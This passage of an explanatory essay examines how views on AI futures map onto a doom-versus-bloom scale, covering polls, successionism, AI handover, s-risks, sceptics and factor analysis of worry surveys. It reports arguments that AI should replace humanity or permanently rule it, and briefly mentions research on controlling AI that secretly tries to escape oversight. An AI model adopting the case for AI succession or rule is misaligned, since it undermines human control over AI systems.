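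| Average | | +40 | −40 |

Catastrophe and human-run abundance are equally likely here and their scores cancel out, so anyone with this forecast averages 0.4 times the score they give replacement. Someone who is neutral about AI successors averages 0. Dee's p(doom) is 30%, and Wes's is 70% if he counts replacement as doom. They give each outcome the same probability, so the 80-point gap between their averages comes entirely from their values.

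### Hopeful futures that most Americans reject

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reported the results in November.

| Answer, in Teslo's summary | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
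| View a future run by AI negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

On work, 20% welcomed the idea and 15% were unsure. Teslo calls the results a rejection of "AI gone right". If that is right, making AI safe would not be enough to move some people to the bloom side. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance and the companies' idea of success a 90% chance, and who scores that success at −20, would average −28. Ruling out extinction would raise that average only to −20.

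The poll doesn't show how many people think like this man, because each question dealt with only one feature of the future. Going by the totals, the share who object to a world without work, want humans to make all major decisions and also oppose legal rights for AI could be anywhere from 5% to 65%. Someone might also dislike the end of work but accept it in exchange for a cure for cancer. People who oppose a future are presumably comparing it with today's world, so their answers don't show whether they would prefer extinction to that future.

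People's answers depend a lot on what they pictured. "A world without work" may suggest an endless holiday to one person and no wages to another. In a survey of 1,035 adults, the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris found that different wordings of broadly the same policy question could shift answers on immigration and transgender rights by as much as 60 points. One version of a question used the phrase "an amnesty program", while the other described a path to citizenship.

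Some people also distrust the pollster. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, called an earlier Blue Rose survey on AI a Democratic Party messaging document because its last slide was about which rhetoric increases support for Democrats. That criticism is of a different survey, but it is a good reason to look at other pollsters' results.

Most of those point the same way. In an October AP-NORC poll, eight in ten Americans wanted humans to keep control of AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure.

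The button result is less certain. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Both polls could be right if some people would prefer to slow development but would rather stop it than continue as now.

By contrast, the Heartland Institute's *41% of Young Voters Support Giving Artificial Intelligence Sweeping Government Powers* (2025) found that 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported a "theoretical proposal" to let advanced AI control most public policy decisions. Among conservatives in the sample, support was 55%. Heartland is an advocacy group, and people may not take theoretical proposals very seriously, but even if overall support were half as high, young Americans would still disagree a good deal about whether an AI government belongs near doom or near bloom.

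### People who would welcome replacement

Successionism is the view that it could be good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) describes a September 2025 symposium in New York for people who hold this view. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though some may only have been curious.

The organiser, AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that happens to be carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences better than any humans can imagine, he thought we should let it. He saw no reason to tie morality forever "to 23 chromosomes". He calls an AI that deserves to take over a "worthy successor", and TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition. Such an AI would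 exceed all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" implies that moral value follows from the other qualities, but a very capable machine might have no experiences at all.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, wrote in 2023 that people should "prepare for, but not fear" the succession from humanity to AI. He later gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons to think it inevitable: nobody is in charge of the whole world, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings tend to end up with the resources and power. He added that people can choose whether to see these AIs as offspring to be proud of. Only that last remark is about whether the succession would be good, so Wes could accept all four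 reasons for expecting it and still be horrified.

The economist Robin Hanson develops the comparison with offspring, calling AIs our "mind children", a phrase he takes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He has argued that human descendants would also come to have values we would find alien, given enough centuries, and that much of the fear of AI is a fear of change that was coming anyway. The comparison is a fair challenge to anyone who wants future people to share today's values forever. It does less to answer the fear that AI will kill people, since children don't usually kill their parents.

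Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that AI could remain "just a tool for us". Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* objects that successionists treat humans as expendable while assuming that conscious beings matter enormously. A successionist could answer that conscious beings do matter and that AIs might be conscious too. That answer is more convincing if humans gradually have fewer children than if AI kills eight billion conscious beings.

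Other people would accept some successors and reject others. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander (2024) describes two ways humans could be replaced. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art and remember humans fondly. In the other, an unconscious AI kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He wants any successors to be conscious, separate individuals who care about things like art and philosophy, and he doubts that such AIs will appear by default.

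Even then, Alexander would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't use force. He thinks that if an alien fleet came to kill everyone and take the Earth, even Larry Page, the Google co-founder who once accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans, would side with humanity. The aliens might be cleverer than we are and just as conscious, but people have a right not to be killed.

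Dee's 40% therefore needs to be split again, and some people will score the parts somewhere between Dee's score and Wes's. One essayist on AI risk guesses that a successor species rather like us would achieve about 70% of the value of the best human future, even if it had killed us, and that a paperclip galaxy would be worth nothing. On a scale where extinction is −100 and the best future is +100, 70% of the way up is +40. If all the successors Dee has in mind were rather like us, her forecast would average +16.

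In *The memetics of AI successionism*, Kulveit (2025) tries to explain why the view spreads. In his account, people who build AI while believing it dangerous are under strain because they also want to see themselves as heroes, and successionism lets them do so whether or not humanity survives. He considers the view false and dangerous. Readers pointed out that his explanation doesn't settle whether humans are the best stewards of the future, and that someone could tell a similar story about people who warn of AI risk, who may enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret. A belief can indeed be both comforting and true, but the strain is still a reason for AI developers to check their own arguments.

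Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label leaves out people who reject AI successors but want "posthumans", such as uploaded minds, to take over from biological humans. They would see this as humanity continuing in a new form, while Torres sees it as another way for our species to disappear. Anyone making a chart would have to decide whether a galaxy full of uploaded minds counts as a world that humans run.

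### Handing over control

A milder version of the disagreement is about futures in which humans survive but AI governs them. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a big AI company who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee said this was not his preferred outcome but was "much better" than everyone dying. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found that many people there saw such rule as one of the better outcomes.

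In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, though such an estimate is much weaker evidence than a survey. Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports one, but Williams argues that Amodei's own writing suggests otherwise. People who worry about AI professionally clearly disagree among themselves. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) reports that Alexander has written that the right prompt for a superintelligence with godlike intelligence and benevolence would be "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." Zhou recoils from that future, even though the scenario assumes that nothing has gone wrong.

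In the Blue Rose poll, 59% of respondents reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI. If a company delivered exactly what the employee hopes for, these respondents would think it had moved the world toward doom, while the employee would think it had helped the world escape doom.

### Fates worse than extinction

Some futures might be worse than extinction, which has been at the bottom of the scale in the examples so far. In Harlan Ellison's 1967 story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, a computer kills all but five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Philosophers use the term "s-risks" for the possibility of suffering on a vast scale, whether the victims are people, animals or digital minds.

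Suppose Yara thinks extinction is as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of abundance and a 10% chance of endless torture. If abundance scores 100 and torture 0, then extinction scores 90. Yara could be certain that humanity will go extinct next year and still land near the bloom end of the scale.

The alternative is to keep extinction at −100 and abundance at +100, and extend the scale below −100. Yara's gamble then puts torture at −1,900. If the other 95% is abundance, a forecast with a 5% chance of extinction would average +90 for her, but one with a 5% chance of torture would average 0. Both forecasts have a p(doom) of 5% if doom covers extinction and anything worse.

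Few people would dispute that endless torture is worse than extinction, but people disagree about less extreme futures. One person would rather humanity died out than lived under a permanent dictatorship, while another thinks life under a dictator would still be worth living, because people would still fall in love and have children. Some successionists might even think it better for humans to die out and leave the galaxy to happy machines than to keep control forever and never let AI surpass them. These successionists couldn't use human extinction to decide where the bad end of the scale should be.

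### Who gets the money and the power

Dean Ball put his p(doom) at about 0.01%, but he also thought it very likely that a large underclass would have little power over their own lives. Whether someone considers that future good depends partly on how much they care about the underclass.

Suppose that in one future 90% of people have lives that score 80 out of 100 and the other 10% have lives that score 10, while in another future everyone scores 60. The unequal future has the higher average, 73 against 60. Someone who judges a society by its worst-off members, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed to judge inequalities, would choose the equal one. Scoring futures by average well-being on a doom-versus-bloom scale therefore means favoring one of these views over the other.

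Many Americans seem to care who gets the gains. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes an earlier Blue Rose survey that asked 12,000 people to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. When asked who should own the machines, respondents most often said that every citizen should own an equal share, and even Trump voters preferred broad sharing to private ownership. In July 2026, Landymore's *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry* reported majority support for forcing AI companies to put 50% of their stock into a public fund.

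People in the larger survey preferred a guaranteed job to a basic income, and even among younger respondents, fewer than 30% thought that being free to pursue their own interests would make a world without paid work a good one. So part of the opposition to such a world probably comes from what people think work is for, and would remain even if everyone received a generous income.

Power is harder to share than money. Teslo describes an interview in which Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, calmly predicts that nearly everyone will become permanently unemployable and dependent on government welfare. He agrees that people should be angry at him, but adds, "I won't meet those people." Teslo worries that people who no longer work will lose the leverage their labour gives them now. A government has to listen to its citizens while it needs them to run the power stations. If it no longer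 needed them, it could stop their welfare payments, and they couldn't threaten to strike in response.

### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher Will MacAskill argues in *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays, that people who worry about humanity's long-term prospects pay too much attention to whether we survive and too little to how good the future is if we do, which he calls flourishing. If extinction scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 100, the future's expected value is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the average score if it does.

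He illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and an average score of 10 if we survive, which gives an expected value of 8. Making survival certain would raise that to 10, a gain of 2 points. Making the future as good as possible, while leaving the chance of survival at 80%, would raise it to 80, a gain of 72. On these numbers, the lack of flourishing is 36 times as big a problem as the risk of extinction.

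Now suppose someone else also gives survival an 80% chance and extinction a 20% chance, but expects surviving futures to average 90. This person's expected value is 72 instead of 8. By their estimates, survival is the bigger problem, because making it certain would add 18 points, while raising the average to 100 would add only 8.

MacAskill takes the low score seriously because he thinks a single moral mistake could make even a peaceful, rich and free civilisation lose most of what it might have achieved. For example, it might mistreat digital minds without noticing, much as prosperous societies in the past kept slaves.

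But a low score also depends on comparing the future with the best one possible. Many people would give a healthy, free and peaceful Earth 95 out of 100 and not count the unsettled galaxies as a loss. This is the same dispute as whether humans who get only the solar system have suffered an existential catastrophe.

### Futures that may have no ranking

We have assumed so far that each future has a score, even if people disagree about what it is. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some goods can't be ranked as better than, worse than or equal to each other. If she is right, there may be no way to score two futures on the same scale, even for one person.

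In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Many people would say neither was. But the two don't seem to have been exactly equal either, because then even a slight increase in Mozart's creativity would have made him more creative than Michelangelo, and that sounds wrong.

The same test works for futures. In one, people govern themselves, work for a living and die at about ninety. In the other, a benevolent AI runs everything and nobody gets ill. Suppose Zack can't say that either is better, and someone then adds a cure for hay fever to the first. If both had scored exactly 60 for him, the cure would raise the first to perhaps 60.1, and he would now prefer it. But Zack welcomes the cure and still can't choose, so the two futures weren't equal for him.

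Chang proposes that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She thinks they can be compared because Mozart was plainly more creative than a dreadful painter, and one could imagine a long series of painters, each slightly better than the last, leading from the dreadful one to Michelangelo. It would be odd if one small improvement made comparison with Mozart impossible. Other philosophers think that "more creative" is vague, so the question of who was more creative has no definite answer.

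A simpler explanation is ignorance. Someone looking at two big jars of beans may not know which holds more, and adding one bean to the first won't help, even though one jar may well hold more. Chang replies that the puzzle remains where people can hardly be ignorant, as when someone tastes a coffee and a tea and finds neither nicer. That is a good reply for drinks, but nobody has lived under a benevolent superintelligence, so it is difficult to tell parity from ignorance when people compare futures with advanced AI.

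Any of these explanations is a problem for a single line, because two points on a line are either in the same place or one is further along. The first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, that a person comparing two gambles always prefers one or is indifferent, rules out a case like Zack's. In 2004 the economists Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a version of the theorem without that condition. Their version represents a person's preferences with a set of scoring rules instead of a single rule, and the person prefers one gamble to another only if it does better under every rule.

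If Zack shared Dee's forecast and his rules scored replacement anywhere from −100 to +100, his position would be a bar from −40 to +40. Eve, at −20, falls inside that bar, so we couldn't place either of them closer to doom than the other on a chart. But moving ten percentage points of probability from catastrophe to human-run abundance would raise Zack's average by 20 under every rule, so he could still call that change an improvement.

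### Letting people use their own values

A scale can let each person decide which futures are best and worst. In the 1960s the psychologist Hadley Cantril asked people to picture a ladder with the best life they could imagine at the top and the worst at the bottom, and to say which step they were on. The Gallup World Poll still uses a version with steps from 0 to 10. A pollster asking about AI could put the best future each person can imagine at the top and the worst at the bottom, then ask where they expect the world to end up.

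This would answer several of the objections above. Yara could put torture at the bottom and Wes could put replacement there, and nobody would need to agree on a definition of flourishing. A pollster could also see whether the same people became more or less hopeful from year to year, as long as their ideas of the best and worst futures stayed the same.

But two people on the same step might share nothing except their mood. Jo and Kit's scores had no shared zero or unit, and giving them the same ladder doesn't create one. The step also wouldn't show what a person expects to happen. Faggella might choose step seven because he thinks a worthy successor is likely to take over, while Carson might choose it because he thinks AI is likely to remain a tool. If Congress then passed a law that kept AI permanently under human control, Carson would move up the ladder and Faggella would move down.

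## Where do people who doubt AI's power belong on the scale?

The fourth name on Doom or Bloom's home page is Ed Zitron, who attacks the AI industry's finances and claims in his newsletter. He comes between Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence next year, and Geoffrey Hinton. A few names later, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru come just before Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. If the names are listed in the order people appear on the line, Zitron is closer to doom than Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, although he doesn't think AI can do very much.

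### What the neighbours expect

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the host, Dwarkesh Patel, introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that unless the AI companies slow down substantially, humans will probably lose control, and AIs with the wrong goals will be "running the show in a couple years". He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automatic in 2027.

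In *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (August 2026), Zitron described a much weaker technology. He had used a language model to fix his son's Minecraft add-on, and the fix took half an hour and sort of worked. He finds these models interesting and sometimes useful for small tasks. When he tried to imagine what they could do in a year, he answered, "the same thing, I guess?"

Zitron expects a financial disaster. In *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (2026), he counts more than $4.6 trillion in obligations for computing, leases and guarantees, and he doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic can pay their share. The total may count some data centres twice, once as a cloud company's lease and again as OpenAI's payments to that company. Zitron wrote in November that bubbles are always destructive and benefit only the wealthiest.

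The same news could therefore reassure Kokotajlo and worry Zitron, or the reverse. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, Kokotajlo would be relieved, while Zitron would expect the crash to come sooner. If AI took over AI research next year, Kokotajlo's fears would be coming true, but the companies would have a better chance of earning enough to pay their debts.

Bender, Gebru and Greenblatt are just as badly matched. Bender and Gebru co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together without understanding them. Greenblatt works on ways to use AI systems safely even if they are secretly trying to escape human control, a danger that would hardly arise with programs that don't understand the words they produce.

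Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, is on the scale between Dario Amodei and Max Tegmark, whose stated p(doom) is over 90%. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus wrote that AI is already causing harm but that the constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse.

Some critics go further and treat warnings of extinction as advertising. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who say their products could wipe out humanity are in effect claiming that their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. Paris Marx makes a similar case in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) and considers AI's environmental damage a greater threat. The news site Zeteo published that essay alongside one by Nate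 Soares, as the two sides of the argument. Marx and Soares both expect AI to do great harm, so a doom-versus-bloom scale would put both on the doom side.

### How much will AI change?

Marx and Soares differ in how much they expect AI to change the world. A person's overall judgement of the future depends both on how much change they expect and on whether they think it would be good. If *t* is the chance that AI transforms the world, *g* is the average score of the futures in which it does, and *o* is the average score of the futures in which it doesn't, the overall average is *t* × *g* + (1 − *t*) × *o*.

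Suppose Nell thinks AI has an even chance of transforming the world, and that the results would be slightly more bad than good. Abe is certain that AI won't transform the world, but he expects a crash, lost jobs and widespread fraud. As before, extinction scores −100, today's world 0 and the best future +100.

| | Chance that AI transforms the world | Average if it does | Average if it doesn't | Overall average |
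|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nell | 50% | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Abe | 0% | unknown | −5 | −5 |

Nell and Abe are at the same point on the scale. If someone showed that superintelligence was impossible, Nell would move to 0 and Abe would stay where he was. If a company built superintelligence, Nell would move to −10, but nobody could predict where Abe would move, because he considers superintelligence a fantasy and has never had a reason to say what he thinks of a future with it.

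In the earlier examples, a future with little change scored 0 for everyone. That score suits Fay, who expects AI to matter about as much as the spreadsheet did, but it leaves out everything Abe worries about.

People can also disagree by degrees about AI's power. Ege Erdil, the Google DeepMind researcher who was Kokotajlo's opponent on Patel's podcast, thinks there is about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50%. The two agreed on much more than Patel had expected, including that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan. Zitron would presumably reject both estimates.

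### Dominance, extinction and replacement

In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026) sort experts first by their views on AI's power. Two of the four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and the other two at Conjecture, an AI safety company.

| Doctrine | Is superintelligence likely soon? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
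| Dominance | Yes | Whoever builds it first keeps control of it and can overpower everyone else |
| Extinction | Yes | Humans lose control of it, then die out or never regain power |
| Replacement | No | AI does some or most of the work people do now, but countries and economies survive |

The dominance doctrine relies on two claims. The first is that once AI can do AI research, even a small lead should grow, because the leader's systems improve themselves faster than anyone else's. The second is that the leader can then use those systems to invent weapons that easily disarm its rivals. People who hold the extinction doctrine accept much of this, but they don't expect anyone to learn how to control superintelligence before building it.

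It is unclear where dominance belongs on a doom-versus-bloom scale. An American might think it wonderful if the United States won and catastrophic if China did. Even a victory could go badly, because anyone who seized control of the winning system could overthrow the government that paid for it.

Replacement's supporters are spread across most of the line. Amadori and colleagues say they range from highly optimistic to pessimistic, and cite both Marcus, 15th on Doom or Bloom, and Marc Andreessen, 42nd. We therefore can't tell which doctrine a person holds from their place on the line.

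Amadori and colleagues admit that people are also hard to place under the three doctrines. They mention Amodei under all three. They cite his writing on export controls under dominance, list his p(doom) under extinction, and say that *Machines of Loving Grace* can be read as an example of replacement, because in that essay AI automates most jobs without upending the political and economic order.

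Replacement also combines two very different expectations. *Three main views on the future of AI* says that Replacement's supporters expect AI progress to level off soon. That may be true of Marcus, but Amodei expects dramatic progress. Zitron also fits poorly, because he doubts that AI can replace many workers. A reader of the summary pointed out that it also omits people who hope to merge with AI and people who think a superintelligence could have values unlike ours and still leave humans a reasonable future.

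Other writers group people by what they fear. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* puts Gebru and Marcus among those who worry most about how powerful humans will use AI. Gebru worries about big technology companies, while others in the group worry about foreign enemies, especially China. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, separate critical AI scholars from both accelerationists, who want to unleash AI, and people who emphasise existential risk. Either scheme would put Gebru and Greenblatt in different groups.

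### AI as normal technology

People often mistake the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for scepticism. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejected both utopian and dystopian pictures of AI as something like a separate species. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they did not mean unimportant.

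Narayanan restated the view in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* "We're not AI skeptics," he said, comparing AI's likely effects to those of the industrial revolution. He agreed that today's AI could already transform the economy, but he doubts this will happen quickly. He describes four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work. He thinks the last stage will take decades and has barely begun.

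His main example is the electric factory. Owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators without changing anything else, which didn't work. It took 40 years to work out that they could bring electricity to each machine and so arrange the whole factory around an assembly line.

Narayanan also offers evidence from recent AI. His team found that accuracy rose sharply across about two years of models from three leading companies, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes giving the same result every time and recovering from mistakes. There are also more radiologists now than there were a decade ago, when Hinton predicted they would soon be obsolete.

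In November he and Kapoor launched a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. Their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), uses two questions to describe their view: how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform the world, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow it down. AI might design drugs very quickly, for example, but companies would still have to test them on people. Some respond that superintelligence will remove these obstacles, and others want to leave existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and his colleagues want to reform them, perhaps by making trials faster.

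Narayanan is 27th on Doom or Bloom, between Sholto Douglas of Anthropic and Noam Brown of OpenAI. His rank doesn't show that he expects the change to take decades.

Progress in 2026 has badly weakened one of his supporting arguments. In July he said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the flashes of insight behind great scientific discoveries, though he allowed a few narrow exceptions. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. By December, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) could list AI proofs of the more general version of the hypothesis and of other results of similar stature.

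Narayanan can reply that a computer can check a proof, and he had predicted that AI would keep improving at work that is easy to check. Open-ended research still seems harder for AI. In a test by his and Kapoor's team, expert reviewers rejected the papers on AI research that leading AI agents wrote.

Narayanan's claim about decades of slow adaptation has held up so far, but it has not been tested much. That may change next year. He says his framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI improving itself, and he thinks even that would not suddenly put everyone out of work. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 and offices look much the same in 2029, he will have been right on an important point where Kokotajlo was wrong.

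Zitron's forecast of "the same thing" has held up less well, because the Riemann proof came less than three months later. His financial argument could still be correct, because a company can own a model that proves famous theorems and be unable to pay its bills.

Critics disagree about whether the normal-technology view underestimates or overestimates AI. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the blogger theahura argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will be able to do everything a human can, and sees no reason why it won't. This leaves out Narayanan's point that even a superintelligence might have to wait ten years or more for a clinical trial. Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, thinks the normal-technology view overestimates AI. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), she says that AI still doesn't work as advertised and that calling it normal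 makes its spread sound like inevitable progress.

Narayanan's place on the scale depends heavily on his forecast. He told his audience that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be "already dystopian", whether or not the AI had good goals. If he came to expect what Kokotajlo expects, he might move most of the way to the doom end without changing any of his values.

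### What doomers and accelerationists share

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that doomers and accelerationists are much closer to each other than either group is to critics like Gebru. In 2023 they coined the term TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Mathur (2026) writes in *P(doom)* that they think these movements grew out of the same traditions and assumptions, and that people inside them are too immersed to notice this.

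On this account, doomers and accelerationists agree that developers can build superintelligence, that it may come soon and that it would remake the world. They disagree about whether it would go well. A doom-versus-bloom scale shows only this disagreement, so it puts them at opposite ends. The essay *ai as a psychosocial singularity* compares the two groups to different denominations of one religion.

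Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst, has pictured the debate as a horseshoe instead of the usual line. People who expect AI to be enormously powerful are at the two ends, which nearly touch, and those who expect less are at the bend.

Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, gives a reason to doubt both ideas. He thought only a handful of the people called AI optimists were looking forward to superintelligence. Most didn't believe in it and were cheerful about technology in general. If he was right, many people at the bloom end don't share the doomers' assumptions and belong at the bend of the horseshoe instead of its tip. His claim was based on his impression rather than a survey, and two years of AI progress may have changed some minds.

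A belief can spread through a particular set of movements and still be true. Hinton and Bengio, for example, came to worry about AI after careers building neural networks. Gebru and Torres have a good case for examining the belief in superintelligence more closely, but that examination has to look at what AI can do.

The forecasts over three futures show another problem with the horseshoe. Adding a person's probabilities of flourishing and catastrophe gives the amount of change they expect, while subtracting the probability of catastrophe from that of flourishing gives its direction.

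| | Amount of change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Someone certain of catastrophe | 100% | −100% |
| Someone certain of flourishing | 100% | +100% |
| Fay, who expects another spreadsheet | 0% | 0% |
| Hugo, who thinks paradise or extinction is a coin toss | 100% | 0% |

The first two people are at the tips of the horseshoe and Fay is at the bend, but Hugo falls in the empty space between the tips. Zitron would have to join Fay at the bend, although she is indifferent to AI and he is furious about it. Bending the line brings its ends closer together, but a single number still describes a person's position on it.

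### The case for putting sceptics near doom

A doom-versus-bloom scale may not need to show how powerful people expect AI to be. The question on Doom or Bloom's home page is "How will AI change our future?", and "for the worse" is a valid answer. Watters writes that AI "remains a major societal problem" whether or not it works. If the scale measures only how bad people expect things to be overall, a sceptic who expects harm belongs on the doom side.

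This can explain why Zitron comes between Kokotajlo and Hinton. Suppose Zitron agrees with Abe's score of −5. That is harsh for a financial crash, since it makes the crash as bad as a 5% chance of extinction, or 400 million expected deaths. The table compares that score with the midpoints of Kokotajlo's and Hinton's stated p(doom)s, treating doom as extinction and using two assumptions about what they expect if doom doesn't happen.

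| | p(doom) | Average if the alternative is flourishing | Average if the alternative is today's world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 75% | −50 | −75 |
| Zitron, with Abe's score | 0% | −5 | −5 |
| Hinton | 15% | +70 | −15 |

If Kokotajlo and Hinton expect that a world that avoids doom will flourish, the three fall in the same order as on the website, because Hinton sees a large chance of something wonderful while Zitron sees a small loss and nothing to make up for it. If Kokotajlo and Hinton instead expect that such a world will be much like today's, Zitron is the furthest of the three from doom.

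Even when a list of names has the order right, it hides the distances between them. At −5, Zitron is just left of the middle and at least 45 points from Kokotajlo. He would be much closer only if he thought a crash was almost as bad as an even chance of everyone dying. Because of the word "doom", someone who sees Zitron listed right after Kokotajlo will probably assume, wrongly, that Zitron fears superintelligence.

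## How many dimensions do surveys find in people's views?

Questions about AI's power, dangers and benefits are separate, but people's answers to them might be correlated. If nearly everyone who expected powerful AI also feared it, a single scale would describe people's views well enough for most purposes. Psychologists have a standard way to check survey answers for this kind of pattern.

### How factor analysis works

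Factor analysis estimates how many underlying dimensions explain the correlations among survey answers. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1. At 1, two sets of answers rise and fall together exactly. At 0, neither helps predict the other, and at −1, one always falls as the other rises.

Suppose a researcher asks people how far they agree with two statements about AI's danger and two about its power. The analysis then has three steps:

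1. Work out the correlation between every pair of statements. Four statements make six pairs.
2. Find the weighted total of the answers that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between people. This is the first factor. Then find another total, unrelated to it, that accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on.
3. Compare the shares. If the first factor's share is much larger than any other, one line describes the answers fairly well.

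(Strictly speaking, these steps describe principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper also sets aside the variation that is peculiar to each question, but the two methods often lead to the same conclusion.)

If the two danger statements correlate with each other at 0.6, and the two power statements do too, the result depends on how strongly the danger statements correlate with the power statements.

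| Correlation between danger and power | First factor | Second factor | The other two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 10% | 20% |

Describing people's views clearly takes two lines in the top row, but one is enough in the bottom row. The middle row is a matter of judgement.

The researcher could also get a single dimension by leaving questions out, because factor analysis can only find dimensions that the questions cover. With only the two danger statements, the first factor would explain 80% of the variation in all three cases, even if people's views about AI's power had nothing to do with their fears.

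### A single line of worry

Americans' worries about AI seem to vary roughly along one dimension. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey in which the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 American adults to rate 16 possible concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The concerns appeared in random order and ranged from low-quality AI content and chatbot romances to armed drones and superintelligence.

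All the concerns correlated positively with each other, at 0.48 on average, and the first factor explained about half of the variation. That share is consistent with the average correlation. If *k* questions all correlate with each other at *r*, the first factor's share is (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*, which is 51% for 16 questions at 0.48. Each of the other fifteen factors would then explain about 3%.

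It therefore makes sense to speak of how worried someone is about AI in general. A person's average over the 16 concerns should also be a reliable measure. By a standard formula, people's averages would correlate at about 0.94 with their averages over another 16 concerns of the same kind.

But respondents didn't rate any hopes. A low average worry rating could belong to someone like Fay, who expects AI to be another tool like the spreadsheet, or to an enthusiast who can't wait for superintelligence. The dimension Clearer Thinking found runs from unworried to worried, so it covers only the doom half of a doom-to-bloom scale.

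It is also unclear why the worries go together. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suspects that people often decide how bad things are in general and then answer specific questions to match. He was puzzled by a survey of climate experts in which those who expected the worst damage, and had the least confidence in current efforts to limit it, were more opposed to deliberately cooling the planet. He would have expected them to be keener on alternatives to those efforts.

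Heninger proposed asking people several questions that all bear on doom but have no obvious connection to each other, such as how soon AGI will arrive, how hard it is to teach an AI values and how hard it is to design good rules for AI research. If all the answers lean the same way, people are probably relying on a general sense of doom instead of a detailed model of the world. He spot-checked three pairs of questions from the 2022 AI Impacts survey and saw no correlation, though he wasn't sure whether this meant that the researchers surveyed had several detailed models or not even a simple one.

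The 16 concerns come close to Heninger's test, since disliking AI "slop" is no obvious reason to fear armed drones. A general mood could explain why the two worries go together. So could a habit of choosing high numbers, because every question used the same scale and higher numbers always meant more worry. It may also be that people who think AI is very capable expect better scams, more job losses and superintelligence. In that case, the worry scale would partly measure how powerful people think AI is.

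### Hope and fear on one scale or two

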